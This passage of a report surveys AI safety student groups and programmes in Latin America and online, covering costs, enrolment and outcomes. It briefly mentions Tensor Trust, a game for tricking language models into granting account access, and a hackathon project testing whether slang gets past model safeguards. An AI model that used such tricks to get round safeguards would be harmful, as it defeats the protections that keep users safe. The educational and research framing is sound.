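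*AI Safety Camp South Africa*, a funding appeal by Condor Camp, reports a survey of people who had attended the last two Brazilian camps 6 or 12 months earlier. About 70% responded. Overall, 32% of participants had shifted towards careers in AI safety, and 47% found the camp very helpful for their careers. At the latest camp, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it. People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and those who gained least were probably less likely to respond.

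Two former participants wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability and started a class on it at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro. FGV names seven of its students who attended one camp and two earlier participants who helped run it. Two of these nine, Juan Belieni and João Lucas Duim, later joined the board of a regional AI safety network.

In November 2024 Condor held a camp in South Africa for 24 people. It cost $61,004, or about $2,500 per participant, compared with €1,500 at an ML4Good bootcamp. A third of the participants applied for entry-level positions; all of these applicants passed the initial screening, and two reached later stages. Six participants founded groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, though neither group was in AISafety.com's directory in May 2026. Condor also asked participants what was keeping them out of the field. By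 the end of the week, the number worried about lacking knowledge had fallen from 15 to 8, but the number worried about funding had risen from 5 to 10, perhaps because they had learned how hard it is to get paid for this work.

It is unclear why Condor closed. The collapse of FTX can't be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy's large grant came afterwards. One of the organisers, Carolina Oliveira, left before the South African camp, so the loss of staff may have contributed.

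The AI Futures Fellowship, based at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City, invited students and early-career researchers from around the world to spend January and February 2024 there. Each fellow would agree a project with a mentor, usually leading to a research report, and attend weekly seminars. Mentors received $1,000 and could work from abroad. The organisers also rented an office and, in *Visit Mexico City in January and February*, offered its spare desks to visiting researchers.

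There is no public record of what the fellows produced or why the fellowship ended. Its design would have made it hard to build a local community, because fellows and visitors could come from anywhere, some mentors were never in Mexico, and the office was open for two months. A Mexican student who attended would have met many people in the field, but most of them would have left by March.

### From a first course to a scholarship in Buenos Aires

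Eitan Sprejer, who has a master's degree in physics, and Luca De Leo, who left a master's course in computer science, founded BAISH in 2024. Many of its members study at the University of Buenos Aires. The university is public, charges Argentines no fees for a first degree, and admits anyone who completes a set of introductory courses. It is also among the world's top 100 universities in some rankings. Like ETH Zurich, it is hard to classify as either elite or non-elite.

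Counts of BAISH's members vary. BAISH's home page mentions more than 120 members in one place and chat groups of more than 140 and 190 in others. The group's mid-2026 funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, puts the WhatsApp community at over 250. Joining a chat group takes little effort, so attendance is a better guide to the group's size. The monthly social events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers.

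A newcomer who wants to do research can take four steps. BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals* describes the first, a 13-week course based on BlueDot's online syllabus. Participants read or watch two to three hours of material at home, then meet on Friday afternoons for two and a half hours. The first nine sessions are discussions, and in the last four each participant works on a small project with a mentor. A certificate requires seven of the nine discussions and a finished project. Most of the reading is in English, so applicants need good English.

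The second step is a Tuesday workshop in which members discuss a recent safety paper and then implement its methods themselves. BAISH's *AIS Research Workshop* requires at least five hours a week, including three at home. Reproducing a paper teaches students how much work a result takes, and they don't need a research idea of their own. Members also present papers to one another every other Thursday and post the recordings on YouTube.

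The next step is short research sprints, many of them hackathons run by Apart Research, a nonprofit that also mentors teams after the event. In June 2025 De Leo's team won first place for finding four loopholes in a proposed ban on developing superintelligence and suggesting ten changes to close them. In September another of his teams came second with a toolkit for improving tests of whether AI models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

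The last step is AISAR, a six-month research scholarship at the university. Two researchers, Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé, set it up with a $77,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025. *AI Safety Argentina* (Good Ventures, 2025) says the scholarship was meant for master's students and recent graduates, who would work with established researchers at the university's computer science institute. Scholars work 20 hours a week for $600 a month, plus a budget for computing. Their pay comes to about $7 an hour, half the rate at ILINA in Kenya. AISAR also runs online talks for anyone who registers. In *Seminario AISAR* (2025), Martinez Suñé invited the computing department's mailing list to hear Nora Ammann, who works on a British government programme to build AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

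By mid-2026 more than 80 people had taken BAISH's courses, and AISAR had supported six scholars and was about to take 15 more. BAISH says it helped place at least five members in full-time AI safety jobs and 20 in outside fellowships and training programmes, eight of them in ML4Good. The job count includes BAISH's own directors. De Leo had been involved in AI safety since 2016, so not everyone's interest in the field came from BAISH. Even so, few groups so far from a hub report so many members going on to further training within about two years.

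### Two papers with BAISH authors

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), one of the papers on BAISH's list, is about debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The method assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers have usually tested it by telling one model to defend a wrong answer, but Carro and colleagues point out that the model isn't lying if it believes that answer.

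They therefore chose 300 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. To find out what four models believed, they asked each model every question five times, then reworded the question and asked again. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same. Before a debate, they told a model about a judge who was likely to disagree with it, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like, but they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Strangely, when another model compared individual arguments, it preferred the ones that went against the writer's beliefs.

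Carro and colleagues also found that the model that spoke second in each round had a significant advantage, because it could answer an argument its opponent had just made. Anyone using debates to train a model would need to correct for that. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model told to stay neutral, judged all the debates, so human judges may respond differently.

The other paper, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), is about using language models to grade other models' answers. A grader's scores can change with small differences in its instructions. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues used ten graders, each of which scored one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained a small model to combine the scores. Across 2,000 answers, the combined score explained about 58% of the variation in the ratings it was meant to predict, compared with 50% for a simple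 average of the ten. The trained model was also less affected when some graders became too harsh or too generous.

Despite the title, the answers were rated by a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, as a substitute for human raters. The results show that the method can predict a model's imitation of different people, but the experiment did not test whether it can predict real people's preferences. The main authors worked in Buenos Aires, Bogotá and São Paulo through Apart Research and presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

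On its research page, BAISH promises to take students "from curious to published" and lists seven works. Sprejer is an author of three, including both of these papers, and De Leo of three others. The seventh, a master's thesis by Joaquín Machulsky on debates with a weak judge, is the only one not written by a founder. The list is good evidence that people in Buenos Aires can do safety research, but weak evidence that the four steps turn ordinary members into researchers. That may change, since the first AISAR scholars began only in the second half of 2025 and papers often take longer than six months.

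### What FAIR is

The Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 found no university laboratory for technical alignment research there. However, BAISH's *Our Programs* lists a sister project, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), and describes it as an AI safety research organisation at the University of Buenos Aires that works on alignment, existential risk, governance and the evaluation of AI systems.

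FAIR is a research group within IALAB, the university's innovation and artificial intelligence laboratory, and is separate from BAISH. Six of the debate paper's 12 authors belong to FAIR and two to BAISH. IALAB works largely on AI and law. Infoem's *Programa Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, the outline of a course that uses IALAB's projects as examples, lists lawyers, judges, officials and programmers among the intended students.

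FAIR led a study on one of the field's central problems, so the regional map is wrong if it means that no university group in Latin America does technical safety research. But the paper's two senior advisers worked elsewhere, one at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Argentina and the other at a research institute in Spain. A student could probably find a project at FAIR, but it is unclear whether the group has its own computing resources or permanent research posts, the kind of long-term employment that the map's author had in mind.

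Sergio Abriola, an assistant professor in the university's computing department, also advises BAISH. His *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (2024) sets out a mostly theoretical course on why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals and how people might keep control of it. One topic is the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get itself switched off.

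### Groups in Chile, Brazil and Mexico

AI Safety @ UC Chile, a student group at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, recruited students with a contest based on Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to trick a language model into letting them into someone else's account. The game lets students try to break an AI system without programming, which makes it a good way to start a conversation about safety. The contest drew far more last-minute sign-ups than the group expected. Three of the people who signed up then applied to its introductory fellowship, and the group admitted all three. It published no figures on what its members did later.

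Rio de Janeiro has a large pool of talented students, partly because at least two schemes pay for science olympiad medallists from across Brazil to live there. Students founded impactRIO in July 2023 and called it the country's first AI safety group. In its first year, 26 people completed at least one of its courses. Five of the eleven members who applied to Condor Camp got in, as did three of the eight who applied to ML4Good.

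The group's university, which the director doesn't name, wanted to become a Latin American centre for AI. After about a year, it told the organisers that it disagreed with the group's existence and, at least for a time, stopped helping it. The organisers thought they had followed the rules, but important staff had apparently not heard about the group. The director concluded that organisers should tell everyone concerned whenever they ask for permission. A supportive professor might have argued the group's case.

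According to impactRIO's director, dozens of able, altruistic people in its circle were already studying AI or doing research to make it more capable. They were hard to win over to safety because nobody at the university could supervise them, and the group had little else to offer them. Araujo worried that outreach might lead people into capabilities research, but some of these people were already doing it.

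Brazilian students also held a hackathon in December 2023 in Ribeirão Preto, a city in the interior of São Paulo state. The organisers called it the country's first on AI alignment. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* reports that it drew 30 students and three submissions. At the University of São Paulo, a group founded at the same time as impactRIO appeared to be inactive within a year. AI Safety Brazil now covers risks from bias to catastrophe, which is sensible in a country where most of the debate is about present harms. It has published too little to show whether this attracts students who would avoid a group concerned only with catastrophe.

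AI Safety México works with universities but isn't tied to one campus. It ran a pilot survey of students, professors and researchers in Yucatán, adapted from an international survey of AI experts. *AI-Safety Mexico* reports broad agreement among respondents that the government should regulate AI and set up a specialised safety agency. The survey was mainly meant to test the questions for a national version, so it can't show what Mexicans in general think. Members also met to discuss an international report on AI safety before a regional machine learning conference in 2026, where one of them put the group's questions to researchers. An unsigned directory, AI Assurance Standard's *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, credits the group with a project that monitors Mexican AI regulation.

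The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS), which launched online in June 2025, tries to connect these efforts. It works in English, Spanish and Portuguese and keeps a directory of people interested in AI safety. LANAIS lists nine board members, four from Brazil, two from Colombia, and one each from Argentina, Chile and Ecuador. Three of them, Sprejer, Augusto Bernardi and the late Fernando Avalos, wrote the paper on combining graders. Oliveira, Belieni and Duim are also on the board, so some of Condor's people have stayed involved since the camp closed. A student in a city without a group could use the directory to find a collaborator, but LANAIS has published no figures on how many people do.

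### The hackathons of June 2026

Apart Research and local organisers held a hackathon at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia on 19–21 June 2026. Teams had a weekend to produce a short research report. AI Safety México ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara, which Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*. Of 106 people who registered, 65 took part: 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online. Most were students or had recently started work, and none had done AI safety research before.

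The Mexican sites cost about 38,728 pesos in total, or 596 pesos (about $35) per attendee. Universities and a Jalisco state innovation centre provided the venues free, so the organisers spent most of the money on food and logistics. In Bogotá, Jose Gelves spent about $3,430 on 33 people, or $104 each. Gelves (2026) says in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that he rented a large house, served seven meals and helped some participants with travel. Neither figure includes the organisers' unpaid time, and Apart paid separately for the prizes and judging.

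AI Safety México reports 19 projects. One tested whether Mexican slang gets around a model's safeguards, and another looked for gaps in models' cultural knowledge. During a practice round on the first day, the organisers found that many participants had come expecting to build a product, a problem that organisers in India also face. Mentors then helped the participants turn their product ideas into research questions.

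One Mexican project ranked in the top 20% of all submissions, and four ranked in the top half. The organisers call this notable for beginners, but a typical set of 19 projects would have about four in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top half. Results vary widely across the seven Latin American sites.

| Site | Projects | In the top 20% worldwide | Winners and honourable mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
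| Bogotá | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Florianópolis | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mérida | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Guadalajara | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Santa Cruz, Bolivia | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For sites outside Bogotá, Gelves relies on the locations that teams reported, which may be why he counts only 14 projects for the two Mexican sites. Selection probably explains much of Bogotá's success. The Bogotá site accepted about 60 of its 179 applicants, after asking each applicant what problem they wanted to work on and how they would start. AI Safety México wanted beginners. Organisers looking for future researchers could copy Bogotá, but Mexico's approach is better for introducing a campus to the subject.

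Few people are known to have continued with a formal programme. Apart selected one Mexican team for its fellowship, to develop a proposal for how a middle power could regulate AI and protect its sovereignty. In Bogotá, 9 of the 16 participants who answered a survey said they were continuing their project or starting related work, and 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety. They answered soon after an exciting weekend, and Gelves himself advises readers to treat the answers with caution.

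### Senior researchers, institutions and money

According to the regional map, Latin America already has talented beginners but lacks senior researchers, permanent institutions and varied funding. The groups' accounts largely support this. Students in Rio couldn't find a supervisor. In Bogotá the strongest technical mentors were online, because most of Colombia's leading AI safety researchers live abroad. BAISH says it lacks senior people and people who can give it enough time, which limits its growth.

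But the senior people these groups need are sometimes organisers rather than researchers. Gelves concluded that organisers' time was the main limit on his work, since he had to fit the event and the follow-up work around a full-time job. BAISH has 16 volunteers and pays a part-time operations manager and some community managers with money its directors donated. A professor who supervises two students a year can't also recruit, arrange courses and write grant applications. Hiring an experienced organiser might help a group as much as adding another researcher, and would probably cost less.

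A permanent laboratory would give graduates somewhere to work after AISAR, while a permanent university course would bring in new students each year. Neither is secure just because a university hosts it, as impactRIO found. In Buenos Aires, several researchers in different parts of the university have taken up AI safety, so the work there depends less on one official's goodwill. The region's other candidates for a safety laboratory include a centre at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, which has built a test in English and Portuguese of whether models refuse harmful requests about some minority groups more readily than others.

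The map's author estimates that Open Philanthropy has given roughly $800,000 to build AI safety capacity in the region. Public records make this plausible but possibly too low. Good Ventures lists $652,465 for Condor and $77,000 for AISAR, a total of $729,465, not counting Condor's June 2023 grant. Condor received most of the known money and still closed, which suggests that even a large grant doesn't make a programme permanent. Having more donors would protect a programme if one of them withdrew.

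BAISH reports $60,500 from four funders: grantmaking.ai, BlueDot, Coefficient Giving and Kairos. Kairos relies on Coefficient Giving, so the four are less independent than they look. BAISH says in its appeal that its contracts have not allowed it to spend its funding on salaries. It estimates that $27,000, about 4% of a single grant to Condor, would pay for a full-time community lead and a part-time operations manager for six months. For $45,000 it would add someone to lead its planned work on AI governance. Universities and a state government have lent rooms to Mexican organisers, but no Latin American funder is known to pay the salary of someone running a student AI safety group.

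## Online courses and fellowships for students without a local group

A student whose university has no AI safety group can take an introductory course by video call, join a research project with a mentor abroad, or enter a weekend hackathon. The main programmes are free, but some are now very hard to get into.

### From Cambridge reading groups to monthly courses

The largest provider, BlueDot Impact, grew out of student organising and traces its history to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, the year Richard Ngo put together the AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus. Two staff members at Cambridge's effective altruism group ran a larger online version in 2022, and BlueDot became a separate organisation that year. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total passed 10,000 in 2026.

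Applicants to the 2022 course sent a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience and career plans. BlueDot has since automated much of the administration, using software to score applications against set criteria, collect people's availability and sort them into cohorts. The weekly pattern is the same as on a campus course, but the groups are slightly larger. BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews* describes groups of five to eight people who work through set activities with an expert facilitator on a call. Participants whose timetables change can switch to another cohort, an option a small campus club can rarely offer.

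Participants finish with a project of their own. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half of the participants on that course completed one, up from 36% on the previous course. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, so about 28% of participants produced a high-quality project. Two-thirds of participants still attended the eighth session, a higher rate than in Georgia Tech's in-person technical cohorts. BlueDot selects its participants, so the comparison doesn't show that video calls improve attendance.

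BlueDot has also followed up its 2022 course, for which it received 450 applications and made 342 offers. By 2024, 123 participants (37%) were working more or less full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course began. BlueDot estimates that 20 of the other 105 would not have been in the field without the course, and that it helped the remaining 85 find good opportunities or do better work. It based these estimates on participants' survey answers and earlier career plans, without a comparison group, but few campus clubs have followed their members for two years. The course cost £440 a student, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 people who would not otherwise have been in the field.

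BlueDot's current technical course has six units, which cover training safer models, detecting problems inside them, and starting to contribute. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is an account by a participant from software engineering who had already read some of the material. The interpretability unit still changed what they were working on. BlueDot now starts courses monthly, so missing a deadline matters less than it did. AI Safety Hungary's online course had attracted many motivated people from other countries who had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected.

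Local groups reuse these materials, as the organisers in Delhi and Buenos Aires did, so a founder doesn't have to write a course. Many groups now use the AI Safety Atlas, the textbook that CeSIA's staff started in Paris. An estimate on its website puts annual use at about 150 university students, around 100 of them at the ENS in Paris and Saclay, and more than 550 people in AI safety groups. The groups listed on the site include AI Safety Hungary and Paperclip Minimizers, a Russian-speaking group.

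### AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab, which the European network ENAIS coordinates, combines local groups with online cohorts that people with no group nearby can join. Its central staff handle applications and scheduling, train facilitators and provide a Slack workspace, so a local organiser can concentrate on recruiting. According to AI Safety Collab, signing up a group takes about 15 minutes. The programme's organisers ask local groups to talk one-on-one with keen participants after the course.

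In 2025 AI Safety Collab's course lasted eight weeks, with four more for an optional project. Groups could choose a technical track using the Atlas or a policy track using BlueDot's readings, and AI Safety Collab offered both again that summer. The winter 2026 round was shorter, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of 5 to 10.

The German rounds have the most detailed figures. AIS Collab Germany reports that 118 people applied for the winter 2023 course, but 55 of them never attended a session. Of the 63 who did, 30 finished. In summer 2024 the organisers accepted 82 of 83 applicants. Sixty came at least once and 38 finished, which is 63% of those who came and 46% of those accepted. AI Safety Collab later advertised a completion rate of 63%, apparently the same figure. It gives 54% for more recent rounds. A campus organiser who counts everyone accepted will report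 a lower completion rate than one who leaves out the no-shows, even if the two courses went equally well.

The organisers of the German online course received fewer than five projects in the first round and only two in the second. They now recommend making projects compulsory and offering a small prize. Another online course, the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, gives a certificate only to people who attend the discussions and submit something from a four-week project. During the project, participants meet their cohort for one or two hours a week, which gives them a deadline and someone to ask for help.

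By 2025 the course had spread well beyond Germany. It drew 372 applications, accepted 312 people and put 236 of them, in more than 30 countries, into groups. A breakdown of 234 participants lists 32 in London, 15 in Paris, 12 in Berlin, 10 in Moscow and nine in Bengaluru. So a quarter were in three western European capitals, two of which already had AI safety organisations. The breakdown names only two African cities, Abuja and Kigali, with five participants between them, though it leaves out almost half of all participants. Most people who find an open online course may live where AI safety is already well known, even though the course can reach a student in Rwanda.

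### SPAR and the odds of getting in

Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford also organised the early rounds of SPAR, Kairos's remote mentoring programme. SPAR had 18 projects in one of its first waves of applications, and more than 160 participants in spring 2025. It expected to take just over 200 people that autumn, but Kairos reports that it took 309, from 55 countries, for 80 projects. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship had organisers in only 11 countries that autumn, so SPAR reaches many countries where Kairos supports no student group. SPAR doesn't publish how many participants come from each country.

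SPAR participants work on a mentor's project for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. They present their results at an online Demo Day, which AI safety organisations attend. SPAR accepts anyone from undergraduates to people in mid-career. It does not require research experience, and many participants have none. About 45 of the roughly 130 projects in spring 2026 were on policy and governance, and some were in philosophy, so students who can't program have a reasonable choice of projects.

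For its latest round, in autumn 2026, Kairos received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. With 500 places, about 8% of applicants would get in, and with 600 it would be 10%. Kairos hasn't said how many it accepted from the 2,400. If they applied for the spring 2026 round, and each project took as many people as in the previous autumn, there were about 500 places then too, and about 21% got in. The average applicant's chance has therefore probably fallen by more than half. (All this assumes that each of the 6,000 applications came from a different person. If Kairos counted applications to individual projects, the chances are better, because people can apply for several.)

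Someone without credentials probably had a below-average chance to begin with. Suppose a round has *P* places, *s* strong applicants and *w* others, and that a strong applicant is *k* times as likely to get in. Each of the others then has a chance of

*P* / (*w* + *ks*).

Kairos says that many of the extra applications were weak, but that the number of good ones also rose, more slowly. It gives no figures, so this example assumes that 600 of the 2,400 earlier applicants and 1,200 of the 6,000 later ones were strong, with 500 places each time. If strong applicants were ten times as likely to get in as the others, the others' chance would have fallen from 6.4% to 3%. If they were three times as likely, it would have fallen from 14% to 6%. The others' chance depends heavily on how much mentors value credentials, but it falls by more than half in both cases.

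SPAR's *Advice for applying* suggests ways to improve the odds of acceptance. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got into at least one, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. People who apply to many projects may also be keener or better qualified, so extra applications may not explain all of the difference. Mentors choose their own participants and often want a particular skill, so a law student or a fluent speaker of several languages may suit a project that a stronger programmer would not.

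The same page doesn't mention references, which helps a student who knows nobody in the field. MATS, a research programme, requires two. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one applicant who spent 22 hours applying to MATS, and puts the programme's acceptance rate at 5% to 8%. SPAR may now be about as hard to get into as MATS, although it is part-time and suits people with much less experience.

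SPAR advises technical applicants to reproduce published papers and work through ARENA, a programming curriculum for AI safety research. It advises policy applicants to prepare writing samples. Students can do this alone, though a club can provide someone to check their code or essays. Kairos plans to hire research managers to help less experienced mentors, which might let SPAR offer more projects. It is also testing Talent Commons, a database in which AI safety organisations share information about applicants and participants who consent. A good report from an online course might then partly replace a recommendation, though this would be less help to students whom every programme has turned down.

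Those who want a mentor sooner have few other choices. In January 2026 Kairos (2026) told applicants that it would probably not run another round until the autumn. A new programme, Catalyst, pairs undergraduates with mentors for online projects on AI safety, global health or animal welfare. Foerster, Hoffman and Habich (2026) say in *Catalyst Program mentor applications now open!* that they want to reach students at universities anywhere in the world. Their autumn programme was due to start on 28 September. Catalyst accepts experienced undergraduates as mentors, so it can draw on more people than a programme that needs senior researchers.

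### Apart Research's hackathons

Apart Research's hackathons take only a weekend. On its events page, Apart Research reports more than 6,000 participants in 55 events, which led to 22 peer-reviewed papers, or about one for every 270 participants. Most participants can't expect to publish a paper, but they can find out whether they like research before committing several months to it.

People could join the Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 2026 online or at local sites. AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* invited people to work together in Cape Town and directed remote participants to register with Apart. Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) offered a site at IIT Delhi, where the hosts approved each registration. In Zambia, Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka* (2026) welcomed newcomers to AI safety.

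Gelves, who organised the Bogotá site, published how many projects came from each host city and how many of them ranked in the top fifth worldwide. The figures below are his counts added up by country or region.

| Where the teams were | Projects | In the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Latin American cities | 45 | 14 |
| New Delhi and Bengaluru | 35 | 4 |
| Cape Town and Johannesburg | 23 | 5 |
| Three Vietnamese cities | 17 | 6 |
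| Harare, Lusaka and Dodoma | 9 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 87 | about 13 |

About 40% of the 216 projects came from outside the host cities, so many teams took part without a site. One of the winning teams worked remotely from Cali, Colombia. Projects from the host cities did somewhat better on average, with 23% in the top fifth, compared with 15% of the rest. The mentors and other participants at the sites may have helped. But the sites may also have attracted more committed people, and some teams in those cities may have worked from home.

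At the Bogotá hackathon, 33 people came on the Friday and 25 of them submitted a report. Gelves says that most had never done AI safety research. A participant who doesn't finish a project loses only a weekend, so a hackathon can take more chances on beginners than a three-month project can.

Less is known about what participants do later. In a funding appeal, Apart Research describes Philip Quirke, who moved from information technology to leading AI safety research and produced five papers. It also says it used to keep only limited data on people at its local sites. Those participants' later careers would show the most about students far from a hub.

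### Time zones, language and unpaid hours

| Programme | Time | Selection | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, June 2024 | Weekly reading and discussion, then a project | 76% of applicants received offers in 2022 | 67% at the eighth session; 50% finished a project |
| AI Safety Collab | About 2 hours 20 minutes of preparation a week in Germany, plus discussion | Accepted 84% in 2025 | 48% and 63% of those who came, in Germany |
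| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week for three months | About 8% in autumn 2026 | Not published |
| Global South hackathon | One weekend | Varied by site; remote entry possible | 25 of 33 in Bogotá |

Students who have to earn money can lose income by joining a free programme. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts SPAR among the part-time unpaid programmes, below the full-time paid fellowships. Ten hours a week for three months is about 130 hours, which would earn about $900 at the rate AISAR pays its scholars in Buenos Aires.

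Online programmes also have to schedule meetings across time zones. Los Angeles and Bengaluru, which both had participants in AI Safety Collab in 2025, are more than 12 hours apart. AIS Collab Germany recommends asking people when they are free before forming groups, as BlueDot's software does. This works if enough people in the same region sign up. A lone participant in Bishkek may have to join a European group in the evening or drop out.

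Large online events are harder to schedule across time zones. SPAR held its May 2025 Demo Day in Gather Town, an online meeting space, from 10:00 to 14:30 California time (SPAR, 2025). Many of the field's employers are in California. The event fell on Sunday afternoon in Buenos Aires and late evening in Nairobi, ran from 22:30 to 03:00 in Delhi, and started at 01:00 in Manila. Even so, one reader of the announcement was grateful for a way to meet people in the field without paying to visit a hub.

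Language is probably another obstacle, since most of the reading is in English, but none of these programmes publishes completion rates by first language. Students who read English less well need more time for the same article and may say less in a fast discussion. Local groups can discuss the English readings in their own language. Paperclip Minimizers, the Russian-speaking group, used the Atlas for an eight-week course.

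### Can online programmes replace a club?

In 2022, when some effective altruism groups were considering focusing mainly on AI safety, a forum writer argued against it. Anthropic and Redwood Research were receiving about 100 applications for every technical research job, so the writer thought fewer than 1% of a group's members would find work in the field. One reader replied that vague job advertisements had attracted many unqualified people. The writer answered that clubs were unlikely to be the best way to prepare better candidates. The writer suggested that organisers could instead send students to AGI Safety Fundamentals and to workshops shared between universities, which would achieve most of what a successful AI safety club does and take far less of the organisers' time.

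Referring students to an online course saves a student organiser time, because forwarding a link takes only a few minutes. It saves less time for the field as a whole, because somebody still has to lead the discussions. AIS Collab Germany estimates 9 to 10 hours of organisational effort for each person who finished, about the same as other introductory programmes. If a campus facilitator spends three hours a week for eight weeks on a group of six, and three of them finish, that is eight hours per finisher, not counting room booking and publicity. Moving the group online doesn't reduce those eight hours. BlueDot saves time mainly on administration, because one person working a fifth of the time can handle the logistics of a whole course.

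A course can also enrol only people who hear about it. Most of AI Safety Collab's 372 applications in 2025 came through established local groups, and the course did little other outreach, so it would have lost many applicants without those groups. Groups may matter less for recruitment now that AI is so often in the news. Many recent applicants to Kairos's programmes say they first became interested because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the attack by AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. But those applicants went on to look for a programme. A group's table at a club fair can also reach students who have read the same news but never thought of working on the problem.

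In the German surveys, about half of the 18 respondents in winter 2023 said they would not have engaged with AI safety without the course, as did two of the eight respondents in summer 2024. These samples are small, so they provide only a little evidence.

Most of the German cohorts met online, and participants rated the feeling of community at about 9 out of 10. Few people answered, and those who had left early were probably less likely to, but the scores are some evidence that students can become friends without sharing a campus. Keeping in touch after the course ends may be harder. The self-study groups that met online in France soon stopped, whereas the students who met weekly in a Harvard dining hall pushed one another to apply for things over several years. In the 2022 discussion, a reader who liked the idea of relying on outside courses thought that local, in-person activities engage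 people more, and suggested keeping a weekly lunch or dinner alongside the course, which would amount to a small club without its own syllabus.

Online programmes are more likely to last than student clubs, because paid staff keep them running when students graduate. But a club that survives can help a student through the months between a course and the next round of SPAR.

Contact with local professors is harder to replace. Georgia Tech's organisers spent more than a year persuading professors and a dean to support a research centre, and they knew whom to ask because they were on campus. BlueDot can introduce a student in Ibadan to a researcher in London, but it has no reason to know which lecturer at Ibadan might supervise a thesis on AI safety. The student can approach the lecturer alone, though a group with a record of well-attended events would probably find it easier.

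The online providers don't seem to regard themselves as a full replacement for local groups. BlueDot now runs in-person programmes too, and its staff list includes an interim head of campus. Kairos funds clubs as well as running SPAR. For a student on a campus with no group, AI Safety Collab may be the easiest way to combine an online course with some in-person contact. Three or four classmates could take the course together and meet for lunch, while the central staff handle applications and scheduling. If they enjoyed it, they could advertise the next round to everyone in their department.
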